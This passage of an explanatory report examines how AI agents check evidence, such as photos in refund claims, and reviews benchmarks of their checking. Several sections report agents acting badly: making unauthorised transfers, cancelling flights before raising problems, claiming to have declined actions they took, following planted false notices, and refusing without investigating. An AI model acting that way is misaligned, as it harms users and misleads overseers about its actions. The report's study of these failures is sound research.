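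When the researchers removed that record at least half the time, the errors returned, but the tribunal issued just as many verdicts and left no more cases unexplained than before. A manager who watched only those totals wouldn't have noticed a problem. Similarly, a shop can't tell from the number of refunds its agent decides each day whether the agent still receives the original photographs.

### When a tool returns the wrong answer

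Agents get much of their forwarded evidence from tools. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, built a set of data-analysis tasks called ToxicBench to test what happens when a tool appears to work but returns a false result. For example, an agent asks which store had the highest revenue and receives the right amount with the wrong store's name. The original table stays correct, so the agent can find the error by checking it. Most of the tables have a dozen rows or fewer, and they contain text and numbers rather than images.

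Tao and Yin ran 118 tasks with a GPT model in three software frameworks:

| Framework | Success with correct results | Success with corrupted results |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% |

They then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to test ways to recover when the software corrupted only the first relevant result. An agent that worked through each task once succeeded 89% of the time. An agent that started over and kept its second answer succeeded every time, because its second attempt could get correct results, but it took 36 seconds instead of 17.

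A third version gave the second attempt the first answer and told it to check that answer against the data. It succeeded 90% of the time by the automatic scoring, less often than the other two-attempt method. The difference may come from the scoring rather than from seeing the first answer, because human reviewers of 20 of the tasks gave both methods full marks.

Retrying was much less useful when later results could be false too. Tao and Yin ran 1,572 trials in which the software could corrupt any relevant result, with a probability between 25% and 100%. In 101 of them, the agent checked and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of those 101, every relevant follow-up check had returned corrupted evidence.

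A smaller experiment on 24 tasks isolated the effect of the evidence. After a false first result, agents that received correct data on their second try gave the right answer in all 48 attempts when they started again and in 47 of 48 when they reviewed their earlier work. When the second try returned the same kind of false data, agents gave no right answers with either method.

An agent that doubts a sales total should therefore check the original rows instead of asking the same tool for the total again. In the vase example, the refund agent should ask for the customer's original file and the clerk's own note, because it would learn little by asking the support agent whether it was sure.

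## Which checks can an agent run on an image, and how reliable are they?

To check a photograph of a broken vase, an agent could do anything from enlarging the picture to sending someone to look at the vase. Three tests measured how often some of these checks go wrong:

- Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, tested 24 detectors and AI models on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, and on 638 genuine photographs.
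- Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tried five detection methods on 200 AI-made images posted on X and 200 genuine photographs.
- Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, measured how well a Google watermark survives everyday editing.

The table lists nine checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. A dash means that none of the three tests measured the check.

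| Check | What it can catch | Price | Measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the image again or enlarge part of it | Misreading | One more model call | – |
| Compare it with page code or a database | Misreading, outdated evidence, some fakes | A quick lookup | – |
| Read signed data about its origin | Some fakes and old photographs | Almost nothing | Missed all 200 AI-made images from X |
| Look for a watermark | AI-made or AI-edited images from some companies | A quick query, with usage limits | Missed 0.28% of marked images after editing, with 0.1% false alarms. Missed 82% of AI-made images from X, with no false alarms in 200 |
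| Search the web for copies | Reused and outdated photographs | One search per image | – |
| Run a forensic detector | AI-made or edited images | One model run | The best-scoring model missed 40%, with 1.6% false alarms. Ten specialised detectors averaged 72% and 12% |
| Ask the source through a separate channel | Forged or outdated approvals, misreading | Minutes to days | – |
| Ask for a fresh photograph | Reused and outdated photographs | The customer's time | – |
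| Send a person to look, or have the item returned | Most false claims about the item's condition | Travel or shipping, plus staff time | – |

None of these checks targets instructions planted in a picture. A database lookup or an inspection can still stop an agent from making a payment based on those instructions, because neither depends on the text in the picture.

### Looking again and looking it up

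An agent that enlarges part of a picture should also keep the whole picture in view, because the surroundings can contain evidence. Yu and colleagues tested 126 fakes from posts and collages, first with their surroundings and then cropped. After cropping, the share that general-purpose AI models caught fell by an average of 12.8 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 61.9% to 34.1%. In one case, the model rejected a picture of a train because of a visible watermark from the video generator Sora, then accepted the picture after the crop removed the watermark.

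A database lookup can reveal a misread order number, because the wrong number will probably belong to nobody or to a different customer. However, the record itself may be wrong or out of date. For example, a refund that a colleague approved a minute ago may not appear yet.

### Signed data about where a picture came from

Some image files carry *Content Credentials*, a signed record of their origin. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera or program records how it made or edited the file and whether it used AI, then adds a cryptographic signature. If someone later alters a protected part of the file, the signature no longer matches.

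A valid credential from an AI company is strong evidence that AI made or edited the picture. A credential from a camera is less useful to the shop, because it can't show that the vase belongs to this customer or that it broke in the post.

A valid C2PA signature may not show that a picture came from a camera. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid. The researchers also changed the location data in a photo from a Google Pixel phone and the date on another signed image, and the checking tools flagged neither change. Credentials can also expire. A signed image from Arizona's state government passed in January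 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for high-stakes uses, such as legal evidence, until its designers fix these problems.

A missing credential usually means little. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). X removed them from every image in Ali's test. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that treating a missing credential as suspicious only makes sense if genuine content carries credentials.

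Suppose 5% of photographs are fake, and 99% of fakes and 95% of genuine photographs have no credential. A missing credential then raises the chance that a photograph is fake from 5% to only 5.2%. If 95% of genuine photographs had credentials and no fakes did, a missing credential would raise that chance to 51%.

An agent can't count on social media platforms to label AI images either. Indicator, a publication about online deception, made 516 posts in an audit and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that a later audit, in 2026, found some progress but also gaps.

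### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot that removes a credential. Google's SynthID uses one neural network to add an invisible pattern to a finished image and another to detect it.

Gowal and colleagues tested a version that Google offers to partner companies. They set the detector to give false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images, then applied edits such as compression, noise and colour changes. Even with the most damaging settings, the detector found 99.72% of the marked images. This was Google's own test of everyday editing, and someone deliberately trying to remove the mark may succeed more often.

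The bigger weakness is that many AI-made images never had the watermark. Ali found it in only 36 of 200 images that people had made with an OpenAI model and posted on X in April 2026. Most were posted before April 25, when the watermark first appeared in his sample. Of the 55 posted from that day on, 65% had it, and some of the rest may have been made before that date.

In October 2026, Google opened a public website for checking files. It recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, but its terms ban bulk checking by software (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Apple will also join, according to Simons (2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes a service that a shop's agent could use instead. The service accepts requests from software and looks for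 both credentials and watermarks, but it finds only OpenAI's own signals and has strict usage limits.

A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a photograph is genuine. If 5% of photographs are fake, 60% of the fakes carry a watermark and the detector finds 99% of those, a clean result lowers the chance of a fake from 5% to 2.1%. If fraudsters switch to tools that don't add a watermark, a clean result will give the shop almost no evidence. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company's public checking tool gives no verdict when it finds neither signal.

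A watermark doesn't prove fraud, because an honest customer may have used AI to brighten a dark photo. The agent could ask for the original file before refusing the claim.

Detection tools may also be easy to fool. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

### Searching for copies

A reverse image search looks for web pages that contain the same picture or a similar one. It can catch a damage photo that someone copied from a review site. It can also show that a photo is too old, if a copy appeared online before the shop sent the item. A shop can search its own past claims in the same way, which could catch cases like that of the customer who sent Bogg an old photo with a tear added.

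Finding no copies in a reverse image search is weak evidence about whether a picture is real. A newly generated picture has no earlier copy, and neither does a photo that has never left someone's phone. A search engine can also miss copies that exist. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) recommends using several engines because one may return nothing.

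Their paper describes a contest for automated fact-checking systems, which combine image searches with written sources. The dataset has 1,297 claims from published fact-checks, each with at least one image. Human fact-checkers had used reverse image search on 67.3% of the claims in the test set. To score on a claim, a system had to give the right verdict and find adequate evidence for it:

| System | Score on the test set |
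|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 0.546 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.537 |
| AIC CTU | 0.347 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.114 |

The winner therefore succeeded on just over half of the claims. These systems used models from 2025, so newer models may do better.

More thorough checking took more computing. *VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC* (Jung, Yoon and Park, 2026) describes a system that collects web pages and images, has three AI agents analyse them, writes 20 questions and answers, and then chooses a verdict. It makes eight model calls per claim. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) describes the third-placed system, which makes one model call per claim and one image search per picture.

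In *Take It All* (2026), Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues timed versions of the second-placed system. One took about 475 seconds per claim on a powerful chip. Shrinking the images to an eighth of their size cut this to 76 seconds with little loss of accuracy. Images that small may be fine for recognising a news photo, but a receipt could become unreadable.

The scores can mislead because most of the claims were false. In the development set, which teams used to tune their systems, a program that rejected every claim would have given the right verdict 92.8% of the time. Jung and colleagues found that VILLAIN gave the right verdict on 90.8% of the same claims, but gave both the right verdict and adequate evidence on 63.4%. Outside the test set, only 17 claims were true, which is too few to train a system well, according to *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild*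 (2026).

The automatic grading of evidence was also rough. It correlated at 0.31 with human ratings of how fully a system had covered the evidence, compared with 0.50 between human raters.

The systems were especially bad at recognising when they didn't have enough evidence. On the roughly 21 test claims labelled as lacking enough evidence, VILLAIN scored 0 and the baseline scored highest, at 0.19. A refund agent needs to recognise such cases so that it can abstain. It would also have less evidence to find, since a customer's damaged item rarely appears in the news.

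### Detectors of AI-made and edited images

A forensic detector looks for traces that AI leaves in a picture, such as unusual patterns in the fine detail. An agent can also ask a general-purpose AI model whether a picture is AI-made. Yu and colleagues compared both approaches, along with language models that developers had trained for forensic work:

| Type of detector | Fakes caught | Genuine photographs flagged |
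|---|---|---|
| Specialised visual detectors (average of 10) | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| Forensic language models (average of 6) | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| General-purpose AI models (average of 8) | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best-scoring model | 60.0% | 1.6% |

The specialised detectors had done much better on older tests. One, PE-518, averaged 95.0% on eight earlier benchmarks but 60.6% on this one, where guessing would give 50%. These figures average a detector's accuracy on fakes and its accuracy on genuine photographs. *Déjà VAE* (2026) likewise reports that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors work on real-world images.

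General-purpose models may lead partly because they can draw on information about news events. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. No model has similar information about a customer's vase. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some models may already have been exposed to the fakes, since the images had circulated online. Either effect would make the models appear better at judging refund claims than they would be.

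Small edits were particularly hard to catch. In one case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph of a storefront, then submitted it as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original photograph and rejected the edited one. In 17 of the benchmark's 20 pairs of original and edited photographs, most systems accepted both versions. Adding a crack to a genuine photo of an intact vase would be the same kind of edit.

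A detector's false alarm rate depends heavily on its training images. *SSAFE* (2026) trained one design on four sets of images and tested each version on recent genuine photographs, including smartphone pictures. One version wrongly flagged 1.7% of these photographs, and another flagged 70.3%. A shop should therefore test a detector on its own customers' photographs before relying on it.

Receipts and screenshots are also harder to check because phones and messaging apps often compress them. *TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on images with a lot of text, such as app screens and posters, and found that the best one became much less reliable after JPEG compression. The AI-made images in this dataset were PNG files and some of the genuine ones were JPEGs, so the scores before compression may partly reflect the file format.

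Detectors usually respond quickly, but a provider may limit their use. A commercial service in Ali's test allowed 100 requests a day, so checking 400 images took about four days.

### When a genuine photograph supports a false claim

Even with a perfect detector of fake images, an agent would approve some false claims. The photograph could show someone else's vase, or the customer could have dropped the vase a week after it arrived. The photograph is genuine in both cases. Yu and colleagues excluded genuine photographs with false captions from their set of fakes for this reason. To catch false claims that come with genuine photographs, the agent needs evidence from outside the image.

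An agent can ask the source through a separate channel. It should use contact details it already has, because a forger may control the phone number in the message. This works best when the person asked has no reason to lie. A courier may be able to say whether a parcel arrived crushed, while the customer would probably repeat the claim. Human fact-checkers consulted someone for 16.8% of the claims in AVerImaTeC's test set.

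The agent can also ask for a new photograph of the vase next to a handwritten code. If the shop has just chosen the code, an old or copied photograph won't contain it, though an AI editing tool could add it in seconds. Asking for several angles or a live video makes cheating harder, but takes more of an honest customer's time.

The most expensive option is to send a person to inspect the vase or have the customer return it. An inspection can show that the vase is broken and that it is the one the shop sold, but it may not show whether the vase broke before or after delivery.

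### What do two checks add to one?

If two checks each miss 10% of fakes and their errors are unrelated, only 1% of fakes (10% of 10%) get past both. But if the second check misses half of the fakes that got past the first, 5% get past both.

The result also depends on what the agent does when the checks disagree. Suppose each check also flags 10% of genuine photographs. The table compares unrelated errors with errors where one check repeats half of the other's mistakes:

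| Rule | Fakes missed, unrelated errors | Genuine flagged, unrelated errors | Fakes missed, half repeated | Genuine flagged, half repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if either check fails | 1% | 19% | 5% | 15% |
| Reject only if both fail | 19% | 1% | 15% | 5% |

Ali measured how much real detectors overlap in the fakes they catch, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The most similar pair scored 0.35. At that level, if two checks each miss 10% of fakes, about 4% of fakes would get past both.

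His five methods together missed 4 of 200 fakes. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have missed fewer than one on average. Their false alarms overlapped much less. Only two of the methods flagged any genuine photographs, one flagging 19% and the other 11%. Both flagged the same 2%, almost exactly the overlap expected by chance.

Requiring agreement between methods therefore worked well. When a flag from any one of the five methods was enough, they caught 98% of fakes and flagged 28% of genuine photographs. Requiring at least two to agree lowered those rates to 91.5% and 2%. The genuine photographs were uploaded to Flickr from 2004 to 2014, so the false-alarm rates may differ for modern phone pictures.

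Yu and colleagues' fakes were harder, and at least three quarters of the systems missed 37% of them. Some pairs of systems still complemented each other. A visual detector called B-Free caught 79 of the 240 fakes that Gemini 3.8 Flash missed, or 33%, close to the 36% it caught overall. Rejecting any picture that either one flagged would have caught 73% of the fakes and wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of genuine photographs.

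A second answer from the same model to the same question is much weaker evidence, because the model will probably repeat any mistake. Suppose a model misses 40% of fakes, and misses 95% of those again on a second try. Asking twice lowers the share missed only to 38%. An agent that treated the two answers as independent would expect to miss just 16%.

A payment record or a courier's report is a better second check, because a convincing fake has no effect on either.

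### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still flag mostly genuine photographs if fakes are rare. This is how many of 10,000 photographs a detector with Gemini 3.8 Flash's error rates would flag:

| Share of photographs that are fake | Fakes flagged | Genuine photographs flagged | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 157 | 96% |
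| 0.5% | 30 | 156 | 84% |
| 5% | 300 | 149 | 33% |
| 14% | 840 | 135 | 14% |

Most flags are false alarms when fewer than about 2.6% of photographs are fake. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from ten mistakes on 638 genuine photographs, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.8% to 2.9%.

If 0.5% of photographs are fake, a shop that refused every flagged claim would turn away about five honest customers for each fake it stopped. It would also pay the 20 claims whose fake photographs the detector missed.

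The shop could run B-Free on the 186 flagged photographs and refuse only those that both detectors flag. In Yu and colleagues' test, B-Free caught about 39% of the fakes that Gemini caught, and it flagged 3.1% of genuine photographs. If the two detectors' false alarms are unrelated, both would flag about 12 fakes and 5 genuine photographs. The shop would then refuse far fewer honest customers, but it would pay out on 18 of the 30 fakes that the first detector had caught. Asking all 186 customers for a fresh photograph might catch more of the fakes, but it would bother the 156 who had sent a genuine one.

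## Do today's agents check more when more is at stake?

To match its checks to the stakes, an agent has to estimate how likely its premise is to be false and how much harm a mistake would do, then use both estimates to decide whether to check. Current agents have trouble with each of these steps. Most of the evidence comes from text-only tasks, so it applies only indirectly to how agents handle photographs.

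### Do agents know how likely they are to be wrong?

Ding and colleagues found that a language model's stated confidence on factual questions can be far from its accuracy. Its calibration might be better or worse when it judges whether a dark line on a vase is a crack. A shop could test this with old photographs of vases whose condition the shop has since learned, by asking the model how likely each vase is to be cracked and comparing those probabilities with which vases were cracked.

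Good calibration on ordinary photographs may not carry over to manipulated ones. Suppose a model rates 1,000 photographs as 90% likely to be genuine, and 900 of them are. Fraudsters then learn to make fakes that get the same rating, and send 300 of them. Now 900 of 1,300 are genuine, or 69%, so the model is overconfident even though it hasn't changed. A shop would therefore have to measure calibration separately on manipulated images, and measure it again as fraudsters change their methods.

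### Do agents notice when an action is hard to undo?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they shouldn't act. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In each pair, the agent should complete one task, while the other has a single change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, that means the agent should decline or ask a question. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

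The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. Models were generally better at acting than at declining: on average, they passed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should decline.

About half of the pairs asked the agent to change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The rest asked only for information. If models were more careful with actions than with reports, they should have refused the first kind more often. An AI judge classed 63.0% of responses as refusals when the task would change something and 62.0% when it wouldn't, a difference small enough to be chance. However, the two sets contained different tasks, and many of the changes may have been minor.

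One group of pairs tested high-stakes actions. The 17 models got about 36% of these pairs right on average, which is lower than their average across all pairs. Among the pairs where a model had completed the ordinary task, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly declined the high-stakes version 77.5% of the time, compared with 10.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Some agents recognised the problem only after they had acted. In one task, a user asked the agent to cancel and rebook a flight, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user without a flight. In 2.6% of all runs on tasks that agents should have declined, the agent took the action and then claimed to have declined. GPT-5.1 did this in 10.1% of the runs where the task would change something.

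Other failures were more common. In 19.7% of runs, the agent went ahead without raising the problem. In another 17.8%, it didn't act and didn't tell the user why, which does no direct harm but leaves the user unsure what happened.

The agents often already had the information they needed. On tasks where the problem appeared only in the result of a tool call, the agent had received that result and carried on in 74% of failures. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required verification tool was missing, then made an unauthorised $500 transfer anyway. Three models tried to send $5,000,000, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

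Newer models may do better. In OpenAI's own tests, described earlier, GPT-6 Astra made far fewer unauthorised transactions than the model before it.

### Judging a refund is easier than preparing one

An agent that recognises a risky action still has to find the right evidence before taking it. Lin and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeActBench to measure this. Its 656 cases cover customer service, engineering, legal and financial work, research, smart homes and healthcare:

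- In 86 cases, the agent judges a proposed action and decides whether to allow it, block it or wait for more evidence.
- In 175 cases, the agent has to investigate, find that it shouldn't act, and stop.
- In 131 cases, it has to gather the evidence and take one action.
- In 264 cases, it has to take two or more actions, some of which depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, a message to a customer might need the reference number that the refund system has just returned.

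Each case has a list, hidden from the agent, of facts the agent must establish before it acts. A typical case requires six or seven lookups. The scoring software records which tool result each fact came from and which customer, charge or file it concerns. It then checks whether the agent established every required fact before acting, and whether the action had the right target and details.

The software doesn't use an AI judge or read the agent's reasoning. When people reviewed 300 of its decisions on whether an action had enough support, they disagreed with five.

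Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two kinds of agent software. One was the software associated with that model, and the other was a shared program called Inspect. They ran every case three times:

| Model and software | Judged a proposed action correctly | Investigated and correctly did nothing | Completed a single action properly | Stopped too early | Acted too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
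| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7% | 63.4% | 60.3% | 34.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, Inspect | 96.5% | 58.9% | 54.2% | 37.1% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5% | 65.7% | 52.7% | 29.7% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Inspect | 94.2% | 59.4% | 47.3% | 35.4% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 96.5% | 49.1% | 61.1% | 35.4% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 83.7% | 56.0% | 49.6% | 25.7% | 39.1% |
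| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9% | 72.6% | 58.8% | 21.7% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Inspect | 94.2% | 67.4% | 60.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7% | 34.3% | 32.1% | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 77.9% | 44.0% | 31.3% | 49.1% | 46.3% |

The best score for judging a proposed action was 97.7%, but no pairing properly completed more than 61.1% of the single-action cases. Because these scores come from different cases, Lin and colleagues also tested three pairings both ways on the same 100 cases. When the agents were given all the evidence and a valid action to judge, they were right 95% to 99% of the time. When they had to find the evidence and prepare the action themselves, they succeeded in 28% to 52% of cases.

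The gap was much smaller when the agent only had to look up the evidence for an action that someone had already prepared. In seven of eight pairings with usable results, agents still did better when they received the evidence, by 5 to 22 percentage points. In the eighth, they did better when they looked it up. Badly formatted answers caused some of these differences. Much of the original gap may therefore come from having to work out the action. An agent that only approves refunds prepared by other software might do better than the single-action scores suggest.

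### Stopping too early and acting too early

The last two columns of the table show opposite mistakes. "Stopped too early" is the share of cases with no right action in which the agent gave up before establishing why it shouldn't act. For example, a support agent might refuse a refund without opening the payment records. Among single-action cases in which the agent tried to act, "acted too early" is the share in which its first attempt came before it had all the required evidence.

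Agents usually succeeded when they waited for complete evidence before acting. For nine of the ten pairings, they did so in at least 93.2% of these cases. The agents' main weakness was deciding when they had checked enough.

Making an agent more hesitant doesn't necessarily solve this. In the single-action cases, GLM-5.2 failed by acting too early in about 66% of runs with ZCode but 29% with Inspect. It failed by never acting in about 1% of runs with ZCode but 37% with Inspect, so its overall success rate hardly changed.

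Lin and colleagues then hid one important record in each of 43 single-action cases and ran three pairings. The agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often than with the record, but still acted about half the time. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had used the tool that should have returned the record.

Agents were more careful when the person making the request falsely said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The number of runs in which they acted fell from 23, 20 and 23 out of 43 to 6, 10 and 6. They may have noticed that the claim didn't match what their tools returned. Warning them that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect, and neither did telling them that the task was urgent.

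Adding irrelevant records led agents to make about one more lookup per run when the important record was missing, but didn't clearly change how often they acted. A shop that counted its agent's lookups could therefore think the agent was being more careful when it was only searching more.

SafeActBench's tools return text, not images. An agent with a photograph also has to decide what the picture proves, and it could accept the damage as proven after a quick look. *EVIDENT* (2026) applies a related standard to agents that use websites through a screen. It tests whether each claim in an agent's answer comes from something it saw on the site, since an agent can appear to finish a task by filling gaps from memory.

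### Trusting a claim that the agent could have checked

An agent may act on evidence without checking whether it is still true. Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026) tested this in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* with a benchmark called EnvTrustBench. In one example, a user asks an agent to upload a payment report to a particular address. The agent then reads a false notice that this address is out of date and that it should use another. It sends the report to the new address, although a current record would show that the original still works.

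Sheng and colleagues tested agents on a benchmark of 55 cases, based on 11 kinds of work such as choosing a billing record, restoring a backup and changing a password or key. Each case includes a misleading or outdated claim and a way for the agent to find out the truth. The researchers ran each case five times with each of 14 combinations of model and software, for 3,850 runs. Agents followed the claim in 3,206 runs (83.3%). The rate was 55.3% for the best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and 96.4% for the worst.

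These figures don't show how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary work, where most of the information they read is true. The benchmark's software also used the results of earlier cases to design later ones. Sheng and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test.

The best combination wasn't clearly more careful when more was at stake. It was never fooled about whether to carry out a database migration, and it was fooled in only 4% of runs about changing a password or key. But it chose the wrong backup in 84% of runs and the wrong billing record in every run. In the database case Sheng and colleagues examined, the agent noticed that a downloaded program would overwrite its decision, so it checked the current records first. The cases differ in many ways besides the cost of a mistake, so we can't tell whether the stakes caused the difference.

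Agents can also make false assumptions without anyone misleading them. *ACCORD* (2026) found that agents sometimes locate the right document or record but act on what they assume it contains, without opening it. A refund agent might find the customer's order and assume it includes the vase in the photograph.

An agent may find contrary evidence and still not use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined long agent runs that had gone wrong. In 68 of them, or 72%, something in the run contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the problem became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in seven of those 68 runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent whose job was to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

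This sample makes agents look worse than they are, because a run in which an agent noticed and fixed a mistake would be less likely to end in failure. It still suggests that requiring an agent to look something up isn't enough. In the ToxicBench experiments described earlier, agents almost always recovered when their second attempt returned correct data, so they can use good evidence when a retry provides it.

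### Checks that cost more than they save

Some agents check too much. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, 1,000 factual questions that it could either answer from memory or look up first. A lookup reduced the reward for a correct answer to between 10% and 65% of its full value. This table shows how several policies did:

| Policy | Questions looked up | Correct answers | Average reward |
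|---|---|---|---|
| Never look anything up | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always look it up | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides, without step-by-step reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model decides, with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides, with reasoning and calibrated estimates | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Looking up every answer more than doubled accuracy but earned slightly less reward than never looking anything up. Without reasoning, the model looked up nearly every answer, whatever the penalty for a lookup. With reasoning, it looked up fewer but responded only weakly to the penalty. Once it had calibrated estimates of its own accuracy, it made more lookups when the penalty was small and fewer when it was large, with slightly more in total.

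*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 written scenarios about working with unreliable partners. The scenarios stated the odds and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step. In 74 scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two partners before work began, and it might later replace one of them. The test was worth its price in 42 of these scenarios and not in the other 32.

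The models bought 108 unnecessary tests out of a possible 224. In 61 of these cases, neither available test would have helped even if it had been free. All but one of the 108 tests examined the partner the model couldn't replace. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would save them 0.046 on average.

Claude Sonnet 5 bought unnecessary tests in 29 of the 32 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Some models also skipped useful tests, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of 42 scenarios. Agents can therefore check both too much and too little in the same set of decisions, and an average rate of checking would hide both errors.

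Whether models use a check also depends on how it is presented. Chu and Huang compared seven pairs of scenarios in which learning about a partner early was worth the price. Sonnet 5 always paid for an explicit audit when the scenario offered one. When it could instead learn by giving the partner some of the work and seeing the result, it always chose the option that was cheapest in the short term.

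GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three decisions in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so at least one current model can judge well whether a check is worthwhile when it knows the odds and costs. A refund agent rarely knows them. In SafeActBench, where the same model had to work out for itself what it needed to know, it acted too early in 45.8% to 50.4% of the relevant runs.

Giving models more exact information doesn't always help. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang supplied the correct probabilities for each partner's reliability. GPT-6 Luna then fixed four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones.

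### What happens when only the stakes change?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the stakes, because the tasks, evidence or available checks also differ. Experiments that vary only the stakes are hard to find.

Ding and colleagues come close to testing this in another experiment with Qwen3-8B. The model had to write a program to read a data file without knowing the file's format. It could test its guesses about the format first, or run the program and see whether it worked. Each test and each run reduced the final reward. The researchers repeated every task four times with the same file and question, changing only how much a run reduced the reward relative to a test.

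For example, if each test reduces the reward by 10%, a run reduces it by about 5% at the lowest of the four penalties and 34% at the highest. When a run reduces the reward less than a test does, it often makes sense to try the program straight away. Testing first makes more sense when a failed run carries a large penalty. The model tested first every time at all four penalties, even after the researchers trained it to earn higher rewards. When they gave it estimates of the likely file format, it began to adjust, testing more as the penalty for a run increased.

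This is good evidence that one small model didn't, on its own, adjust its checking to how many points it could lose. It isn't enough to tell whether the same is true of larger models or of losses that aren't measured in points.

Other experiments change the penalty for a wrong answer but give the model no way to check. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a scoring rule of this kind. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model that has probability p of being right should answer if

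p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

The model should be more than 50% sure before answering when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, 91% sure when the penalty is 10, and 99% sure when the penalty is 100.

*Honesty over Accuracy* found that leading models of the time were "effectively penalty-blind" even when the prompt stated the penalty. Training helped, but models trained on one penalty each did better than a single model trained to adapt to all of them.

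*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models rarely declined to answer as penalties rose, so their losses grew quickly. Part of the problem was that the models didn't use their own stated confidence, which was often good enough to support better decisions. Applying the best decision rule to that confidence improved their scores, but telling the models to use their confidence made almost no difference.

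Other work reports somewhat better results. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews experiments in which models declined to answer more often as the penalty for wrong answers grew, though not by the right amount. They made better choices when they answered the question, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score as separate steps. In another experiment, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even when the stated confidence threshold for answering was only 10%.

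Kim and Jung, cited in the review, found that an instruction to abstain affected models more than the size of the penalty did. So a shop that tells its agent to be careful with refunds might make it refuse more claims, whether large or small.

Wang and colleagues kept the evidence and the action the same and changed only the loss, and their gate checked more often as the loss grew. But they designed the gate to do this, so the result doesn't show what an agent would do without one.

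A direct test of a refund agent would keep the photograph, the order and the available checks the same, and change only what the shop stands to lose. Changing the size of the refund wouldn't isolate the effect of the stakes, because larger claims may also be more likely to be false.

Researchers could instead use a $500 claim in every run, and in half of the runs tell the agent that a payment company will cover 90% of the shop's loss if the claim is false. The customer would receive the same amount either way, but the shop would risk $50 with this cover and $500 without it. With the figures from the earlier refund example, the agent should pay without checking when the shop is covered and check when it isn't.

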